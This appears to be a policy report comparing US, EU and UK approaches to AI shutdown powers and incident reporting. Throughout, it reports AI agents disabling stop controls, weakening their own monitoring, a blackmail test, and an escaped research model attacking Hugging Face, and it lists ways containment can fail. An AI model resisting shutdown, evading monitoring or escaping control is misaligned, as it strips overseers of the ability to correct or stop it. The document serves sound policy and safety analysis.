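Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as a bipartisan bill on 23 July. It set duties that varied with the developer's size, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's promise of "timely reporting of serious safety incidents". Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the original, has since proposed a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress, with no binding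 federal safety standards. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could still block dangerous models, relying on evaluations by independent organisations.

The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, because the government could keep a model off the market without showing that it was dangerous.

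Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the bill. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

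The figures closely match SB 53's but serve a different purpose. The government would not have to wait for 50 deaths, because a sufficiently large and imminent risk would be enough. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (2026) could easily give the opposite impression, since its headline states that the bill "only kicks in" if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are "on the line". It is less clear how anyone would prove that such a risk was imminent, when even OpenAI does not yet know why two of its agents weakened their monitoring.

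Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess companies periodically. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, so one who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment would face no deadline for weeks. AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, but an evaluator might still be lenient in order to be hired again. The draft would also override some state AI laws, whereas the three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

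*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy document, proposes regulation modelled on nuclear safety. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and specify the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The government would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models.

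Under this framework, a model's hazard level would determine its safeguards before anything went wrong, but the framework covers much less of what happens afterwards. Only defence contractors would have to disclose significant incidents, and the framework includes no power to order a shutdown.

### An hour without a stop control

Suppose a haulage company uses an agent, built on a frontier model, to plan its deliveries. The agent disables its stop control so that nobody can interrupt a long job. An engineer notices an hour later, revokes its access and ends the process. The agent harms nobody and loses no data, and the incident does not happen during a test.

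SB 53 probably doesn't require anyone to report this. The agent caused no injury, so only the deception ground could apply, and the agent disabled its customer's control without deceiving the developer. If the agent had falsely signalled to the developer that the control still worked, the developer would have to consider whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The haulage company has no duty to report, though a member of the public can use the state's reporting system.

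The AI Kill Switch Act would probably treat the event as a covered incident, because it lists subverting a shutdown mechanism as an example of loss of control. The other measures would treat the event as follows.

| Law or proposal | Who must report? | Who may intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Probably nobody | Nobody has a shutdown power |
| California's recommendations | The developer, if the wider reporting duty includes harmless events | The state, if it considers this an emergency |
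| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, if this counts as a reportable incident | The Commerce Secretary, if the model still poses a serious and immediate danger |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | The developer, if this counts as a serious safety incident | A regulator in the Commerce Department, if it judges the model dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator, if its assessment finds an imminent risk on the required scale | The government, but only for a risk on that scale |
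| Hazard-level framework | A defence contractor, if the incident is significant | Examiners could review the safeguards, but no shutdown power is proposed |

Nearly every answer depends on how a future regulator interprets a general word such as "serious". The emergency powers would also be hard to use here, because the engineer had ended the process by three o'clock. The same model could still do it again at another company, and only the developer can see what it does across all its customers. A duty to report would therefore be more useful than a shutdown order in this case.

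If the agent had behaved in exactly the same way but its instructions had caused a driver to break a wrist during that hour, SB 53 would probably have required a report within 15 days. When a law requires a report only after an injury, the timing of the warning depends partly on luck.

### Whether to wait for harm

The best argument for a harm threshold is that officials can check whether it has been met. A hospital can confirm an injury, but competent engineers may disagree about whether an agent "evaded" a control or ignored a badly designed one. A few words of instruction dramatically changed Palisade's results, so a law based on evasion could end up penalising poor prompt wording.

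A high threshold also limits what a government can do. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June, so the company has an obvious reason to want governments to be able to block models only in extreme cases. The public has a reason too, because hospitals and schools lose a service if officials overreact.

Advocates of earlier action argue that the threshold comes too late to prevent anything. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories rather than waiting for a misfire. A coalition of 20 organisations made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September. The coalition cites the summer's incidents as grounds for binding standards and mandatory independent audits before deployment, and criticises companies for not being fully open about loss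 of control in unreleased models.

The July attack strongly supports this side. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it, because nobody was hurt and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. If the law does not cover the best-documented escape so far, its reporting threshold is in the wrong place.

The comparison with weapons factories is less convincing. An inspector there knows what a properly built missile looks like, but nobody can yet tell from inspecting a neural network how likely it is to evade control. Triggers based on behaviour also work only if somebody notices the behaviour, and Verma argues that detection is lagging. A company with poor monitoring would have little to report and might look safer than its rivals.

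Separate triggers for reporting and shutdown would resolve much of the disagreement. Suppose a fault like the haulage agent's has some chance of later causing $1 billion in harm. Shutting the model down would certainly prevent that harm but cost its users $20 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 2%. A report costs $20,000 and leads to a fix one time in ten, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.02%. With these invented figures, a trigger suitable for reports would be a hundred times too sensitive for shutdowns.

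A sensible law would therefore require a prompt, confidential report whenever a deployed agent disables or evades a stop control, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would allow a shutdown only when there is evidence of serious and imminent danger that milder measures could not contain. It could let developers group repeated minor failures into a monthly summary to keep the number of reports manageable.

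Penalties for near misses need more care, because fining a company for its agent's misbehavior would discourage it from looking for more cases. Fining it for hiding the incident would not have that effect. US aviation regulators recognized this problem long ago and offer limited protection from penalties to pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

### The open-weight objection

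Critics object that rules like these would end open-weight models. Developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so they could not legally release a model's weights if the law made them responsible for shutting down every copy. Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar argument in 2024.

The objection is strong against a shutdown duty that covers all copies, which California's recommendations could become if lawmakers drafted them carelessly. It also applies, though less strongly, to the SAFE AI Act's liability rule. A developer that had to pay for whatever a stranger's modified copy did might reasonably decide not to publish its weights. That would hurt researchers, who use open-weight models for work that companies do not allow on their own systems, such as Heidari and colleagues' study of models' internal activity.

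SB 53 shows that a law can cover open-weight models without banning them. It defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying", which fits a release of weights, and the developer must publish a report on the model by the time of release. The developer does not have to be able to recall the model. It has to report an incident only after discovering it, so it will probably never report much of what happens on other people's machines.

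Lawmakers could limit a developer's shutdown duties to the copies it runs or controls, and require anyone else who hosts a copy to stop it. This would keep open-weight releases legal, but a public body would first have to find the host, who might be abroad or might not want to be found. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer that later finds a dangerous fault cannot withdraw the released copies.

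## The European Union: loss of control as a risk to assess before harm

The European Union already requires some of the pre-release testing that the US Congress is still debating. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to identify and reduce large-scale risks, even if nobody has been hurt. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this and lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

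### What the Code means by loss of control

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" that may come from developing, selling or using their models. A systemic risk is a risk of widespread damage, for example to public safety or fundamental rights, that arises from the most advanced capabilities. The damage need only be reasonably foreseeable. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

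The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments. It describes loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Shutdown resistance is therefore direct evidence of the risk, even if it has done no harm. The Code also lists behaviour that may lead to loss of control, including deception, self-replication and "resistance to goal modification". Bostrom's argument gives a reason to test for resistance to both shutdown and changes of goal, but the Code does not prescribe a test for either.

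### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a signatory is about to release a coding agent. In the company's own tests, the underlying model disables a shutdown script in 30 of 1,000 runs, despite a clear instruction to allow the shutdown. The company would have to do the following:

1. **Identify the risk.** Loss of control is on the Code's fixed list, so the company can't decide that it is irrelevant. It must write scenarios showing how this behaviour could lead to large-scale harm, taking into account near misses and what it knows about similar models.
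2. **Evaluate the model.** It must run further tests, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour, and then estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. A verbal estimate such as "moderate" is allowed.
3. **Compare the result with its acceptance criteria.** The company must have set these out in a safety framework and justified them. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that the model might switch off.
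4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. It could retrain the model, monitor its outputs or limit who can use it. An off switch that the agent cannot reach is not among the Code's examples, though it would be the most obvious remedy.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** This is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It must receive a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the company has acted in good faith and sent an interim version.

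The comparison with acceptance criteria is the weakest step. For loss of control, the company must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, but it may choose whether to include the model's tendencies. Suppose its second tier covers models that can work unaided for a day, and its third covers models that can copy themselves to other machines. A model that can do only the first stays in the second tier whether it disables the shutdown script in 3% of runs or in 60%, although the company must still consider the test result before deciding. The AI Office should insist that tiers for loss of control include tendencies.

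The report to the AI Office must contain more detail, including the system prompt, an account of how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies must also describe the limits of their safeguards. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later cases harder to identify. This was the problem with Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail test. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company may start selling a model before any official has read the report.

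### How good the tests must be

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself) and external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere). Others must also be able to reproduce the result. Large samples are one way to show internal validity. If the coding agent's true rate of interference is 3%, ten test runs will show no interference about 74% of the time.

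These standards address much of the objection that shutdown resistance is an artefact of the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest rerunning evaluations in different environments and with prompts of varying strength, which is close to what Google DeepMind did with Palisade's test. A company that blames a bad result on the prompt's wording could check this by changing the wording, but would then have to report both results. To show external validity, it could document how the test differs from real use. For the blackmail test, this would mean explaining how often an email assistant learns at about the same time that it will be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. These methods are only examples, and the AI Office may accept others.

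Another requirement could produce more artefacts. Developers must bring out the full range of a model's capabilities and tendencies, using techniques such as prompt engineering, and must guard against a model that hides what it can do. This is the right way to find out whether a model can ever be made to resist shutdown, but the report should state how long testers searched for a prompt that produced the behaviour.

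Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The company can skip this if its model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if it looks for evaluators early but finds none who are qualified.

### When a result becomes an incident

Shutdown resistance in a test does not by itself count as a serious incident. Under the Code, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by 25 July under the five-day deadline, if the rules covered the test. That deadline applies even if nobody is injured, whereas California's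 law mostly requires a report only after an injury.

Near misses have no specific deadline. The October cases, in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, would probably count as near misses. OpenAI might have to update its report on the model in response, but within a "reasonable" time rather than a fixed number of days.

It is unclear how serious an incident must be before the Act itself requires a report. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes the opposite case. Companies that want to obey the law should not have to guess, and the Commission could publish examples of which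 incidents require a report. It already has a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The stop button, and the dates that now apply

The Act's most explicit rule about switching AI off applies to high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what the AI is for, such as screening job applicants or helping to run critical infrastructure. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system can use a "stop" button or something similar to bring it to a halt in a safe state. Cutting the power may not be enough, since a machine that stops halfway through a movement could hurt someone.

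The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Palisade's shutdown script lacked this protection, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not require it. But a preamble only guides how courts read a law, and OpenAI's coding agents would not normally count as high-risk.

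The stop-button rule is also not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it less than a week before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for most high-risk uses as 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
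| The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Human oversight, including the stop button, for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight for AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These models include o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were among those that behaved worst in the 2025 tests.

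### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission increasingly intrusive powers over general-purpose models. *Article 91* lets it request documents and information. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. *Article 93* lets it request safeguards, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

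The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Article 93 oddly sets a stricter test for requesting safeguards than for a recall, which is far more drastic. Before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The article also sets no timetable, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The article is therefore better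 suited to a model with a persistent fault than to an agent that is spreading through servers.

So far the Commission is known to have used only the mildest of these powers. By 31 July it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that such a remark is new in connection with specific incidents.

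Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The formal requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring.

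### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

The investigation may fail on a point of law. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers testing. If they are right, the Act does not cover the research model behind most of the July attack.

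The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and that signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. The Code also treats versions of a model with fewer safeguards as the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, was already on public sale, so OpenAI could not easily argue that turning off its safeguards for a test had made it a different, unreleased product.

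That argument does not work for the research model, which could not be withdrawn from the market because it was never on it. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, and OpenAI had not planned one on Hugging Face's servers. EU lawmakers should make the exclusion end once a model acts on outside systems without permission, just as Congress should narrow the testing exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act.

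### Limits that companies set for themselves

Critics object that developers decide what level of risk is acceptable and then judge whether they have stayed within it. A company under commercial pressure could set a high limit on acceptable risk, or define its risk tiers so loosely that no model ever reaches the next one.

The Code restricts companies' freedom to set their own limits. Tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie beyond the model's current level, and the AI Office sees the whole framework without redactions. Following the Code also doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission can reject a company's criteria. A fixed legal limit would have problems too. If the law allowed resistance to shutdown in no more than 5% of tests, Grok 4 would have failed with one of Palisade's instructions and passed with another. Company-specific limits are tolerable while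 the science is this unsettled, but only if officials compare them and challenge the weakest. The public can't do this because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

The AI Office may struggle to do it thoroughly. It has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in the first months will decide whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture".

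Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the law. Such a developer loses a convenient way of proving compliance but is still bound by the law.

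That reply is correct in law, but officials have less to check when a developer has not committed to a particular procedure. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing from the list. Their models were the least reliable at stopping in the 2026 command-line tests that let models verify who was asking. All three also release open-weight models, which would limit the effect of a recall.

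## Britain's refusal of an emergency shutdown power

Unlike the European Union, Britain has no general law on AI, and its Parliament has debated shutdown powers through amendments to a cybersecurity bill. In September 2026 the government refused to create such a power, partly because a system blocked in Britain could still run elsewhere. That makes it doubtful that a British shutdown power would stop every emergency, but it is a weak argument against having one for systems running in British data centres.

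### Amendment NC12

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's only cross-sector cybersecurity rules, which protect essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have given ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre used or deployed.

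Sobel chose data centres partly because the government can regulate those based in the UK. Sobel made this point in the Commons debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and also said that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market.

NC12 would have let ministers create the power later through regulations, so a reluctant government could have accepted the amendment and never made the regulations. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, whether or not they made them.

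To order a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised a computer system that an essential activity relied on.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
3. The compromise posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

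Shutdown resistance was not in itself a ground for using the power. If an agent had disabled its own off switch, the power would have applied only if the agent had also compromised an essential system. The power could also have applied if a criminal had used an obedient chatbot to attack the electricity grid, because NC12 covered both autonomous and non-autonomous use. OpenAI's 2026 incidents would probably not have qualified even if they had happened in Britain, since none is known to have threatened essential services on a large scale.

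NC12 set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a minister could have acted before anyone was hurt. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) reproduces the bill's definition of a compromise, which includes anything that enables unauthorised access. An agent that had only obtained the password to a water company's control system might therefore have met the first condition.

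The amendment was weaker on unreleased models. A system counted as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, head of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, said NC12 would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The wording hardly supports this claim, because developers usually keep a model to themselves while training it, and the trigger required a compromise that already existed. Ministers could have replied that the bill treats larger data centres as essential services, so a model running in one was available to an essential operator, but that reading would have been strained.

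### What operators would have had to do

The regulations would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure communication channel for ministers to use and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence. The exercises are an advantage over the US AI Kill Switch Act, which does not make companies rehearse a shutdown.

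If ministers reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or might be about to, the regulations could have let them close the premises or turn off the systems. Ministers would have had to give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to apply to the High Court, which could have cancelled or changed the measures, added others or ordered compensation.

The right to apply to the court in Sobel's text covers only action taken over a suspected offence, and notice could come after the event. Computer Weekly describes it more broadly, as a right to challenge a shutdown decision with as much notice as possible. An operator that obeyed an ordinary shutdown order would presumably have had to seek judicial review, in which a court usually considers whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Parliament would have received a report within seven days of the order,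 and ministers would have had to try to arrange a debate in each House.

Like the US bill, NC12 did not require ministers to look for the narrowest measure that would work, so they could have closed a whole data centre to stop one agent.

### No vote in the Commons, and a second attempt in the Lords

Eleven other MPs backed NC12: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's work with Sobel on the proposal and quotes his warning that superintelligent AI "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". The amendment would also have covered less extreme cases, such as a present-day model that helped a criminal cut off a region's water. NC12 mentions superintelligence only as an example in a list of subjects for the six-monthly reports, so ControlAI overstates when it says the amendment could have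 put the first definition of the term into law.

MPs considered NC12 with a large group of other amendments on 16 June 2026 but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three votes held that day, all on other subjects and all won by the government. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

Another amendment in the same group would have required the national team that receives cyber-incident reports to send the AI Security Institute relevant technical information within 72 hours about incidents that materially involved AI. MPs did not vote on that either. Five weeks later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

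Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar shutdown power in the House of Lords with ControlAI's support (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). It too would have covered AI systems and data centres. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure.

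Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the power was a necessary safeguard but would solve only half the problem, because Britain relies heavily on foreign technology. He wanted the government to buy British systems first. Civo would benefit from that policy, but his concern about foreign technology is reasonable. In the June debate, the chair of the Commons technology committee had cited the US restrictions on Fable 5 as a sign of how easily decisions abroad could disrupt British public services. Simon Edwards of the security-testing company SE Labs put more emphasis on a national cyber strategy that takes AI into account.

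### The government's reasons

The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its main reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or another country developed it.

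Some people who worry about advanced AI found this persuasive. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, understood the decision and thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and infrastructure operators. A quotation in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, expresses the same doubt about systems that American companies create.

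The argument works well for a model running abroad. If an agent in a Virginia data centre were breaking into a British water company, closing every data centre in Britain would do enormous damage without stopping the agent.

Suppose the agent is running in a data centre in west London. Stopping it would interrupt the attack even if thousands of copies of the same model were running in Virginia, because those copies would not normally have this agent's stolen passwords or its notes on the company's network. The agent might have moved to another machine before the order arrived, and someone abroad might start again with a new copy. Even so, the water company would have gained time to change its passwords. In the 2026 incidents, the immediate danger came from particular agents and the access they had, but the government argues as if the danger were the model itself.

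If only one emergency in ten involved a system in a British data centre, the power would still be useful in that one. Ministers could fairly object that this might not justify the cost of the equipment and exercises, or the risk that a minister would use the power too readily. Both objections are stronger than the objection that the power would not work in the other nine emergencies.

Cutting off a data centre's power has practical limits, but the operator can often stop one customer's programs while leaving the power on.

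### A power to make users disconnect

The government's argument is also hard to reconcile with other powers it was considering. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Such a restriction would not stop the system running abroad either.

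The government had already proposed "vendor-related directions", which would let the Secretary of State tell an organisation that runs or supplies an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product. UK Parliament's list shows that this would apply wherever the supplier was based. The Secretary of State could issue a direction only if they considered it necessary and proportionate to a national security risk, a safeguard that NC12 lacked.

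These directions could cover a foreign model that a British energy company used, though they are not specific to AI. They are meant to protect the company, so they make sense even if the model keeps running elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt that a model's availability abroad should rule out every domestic control.

This power would be slow to use in an emergency. Parliament would normally have to approve regulations naming the organisations, or kinds of organisation, that could receive directions. Each direction would then have to allow a reasonable time to comply. In urgent cases ministers could make the regulations at once, but these would generally lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The table compares this power with NC12.

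| Situation | NC12 | Vendor-related direction |
|---|---|---|
| A widely available model in a British data centre attacks a water company | Could stop that copy if the risk were catastrophic | Little help, unless the water company also used the model |
| The same model attacks from a data centre abroad | Could not stop it | Little help, for the same reason |
| A water company uses a dangerous model hosted abroad | Could not stop the model | Could make the company disconnect it |
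| An unreleased model escapes during tests in a British data centre | Probably would not apply | Probably would not apply |

Neither power deals well with the last case, which most resembles the July attack.

The bill may already contain part of the power that the government refused. Clause 43 lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. A minister might be able to use it to make a large data centre disconnect a dangerous system, though without NC12's compulsory rehearsals. The government should say, before any attack, whether it reads the clause that way.

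### The plan for incidents involving agents

The government set out an alternative on 12 October in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced action to establish a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan wrote that when agents act beyond their instructions, government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support those affected.

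The government had started planning but did not yet have a working response team. Narayan described "first steps" and said the government was developing its plans with the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The statement sets no date for finishing them. It gives officials no new power to contain an agent, so they would have to rely on the company's cooperation or on existing law.

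The Institute's expertise could help in an emergency. Its more than 100 technical specialists test advanced models, including their ability to copy themselves to other computers. If responders knew a model was good at this, they would know to look for other copies after ending one process. However, the Institute only advises and tests. It is not a regulator and cannot order a shutdown. Clement-Jones proposed a clause in the Lords on giving it powers of inspection and enforcement.

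Britain's early access to models also appears to depend on goodwill. Narayan reported working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and said the Institute was now testing Gemini 4 Argon. A developer in a dispute with the British government might withdraw this access when officials most needed it.

Narayan also expanded a programme that uses AI to find flaws in the government's own software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in code from 18 departments. Repairs like these help wherever an attacking agent is running, so they answer the government's own objection to a kill switch better than most of its other measures, though they don't stop an agent that has already got in.

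The statement's most useful idea for preventing loss of control was to examine how organisations could identify and report near misses. A response team can't contain an incident it doesn't know about, as Australia found with the Medicare breach. A duty to report near misses would give the team more information, provided the duty covered AI developers as well as the British organisations that use their models.

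### Reaching foreign AI companies

On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations would set much of the detail, after consultation with industry.

The amendment could affect AI developers outside Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and require developers to test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. If a British energy company or data centre used a foreign developer's model, the model and its developer could each count as a "critical supplier" under the bill. Smith thinks this could also apply to an open-weight model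 that a British company had built on.

This would give the government a legal basis for some of the testing that developers now allow by agreement. Enforcing it would be harder, because officials could not simply enter a laboratory in California, and a developer with no British business might ignore a penalty. If Parliament also approved the vendor-related directions, ministers would have more leverage because they could stop essential services from using the developer's products where national security required it.

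Smith accepts that AI poses real risks but objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including to find and fix security flaws. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are a fair warning that regulation can reduce access to models, but they predate the amendment and cannot show how much an inspection power would add to the delays. Even a short delay could matter if attackers abroad already had the model.

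The complaint about scrutiny is more serious. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Leaving so much to later regulations makes this worse, because Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations as a whole. Peers could reasonably have asked for the main limits in the bill itself, including what would make a developer a critical supplier and when inspectors could demand access to an unreleased model.

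When Smith's article appeared on 24 October, the bill was still before the Lords, and the Commons had yet to consider the Lords' changes. By then the government had proposed powers to inspect foreign developers and to make British users disconnect from them, but it had not withdrawn its refusal of an explicit power to shut down an AI system in a British data centre.

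## Cutting the electricity: whether a public body could stop a system that its developer cannot

The British government rejected a shutdown power partly because a dangerous system might keep running abroad. American officials might struggle to stop such a system even at a known address in their own country. In a Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut off an escaped AI system's electricity fast enough. Even if they could, the data centre's own generators might keep the system running.

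### Six levels of response

Cutting the power is the last of six levels of response in the paper, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Level | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
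| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | One missed connection leaves a way out, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
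| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

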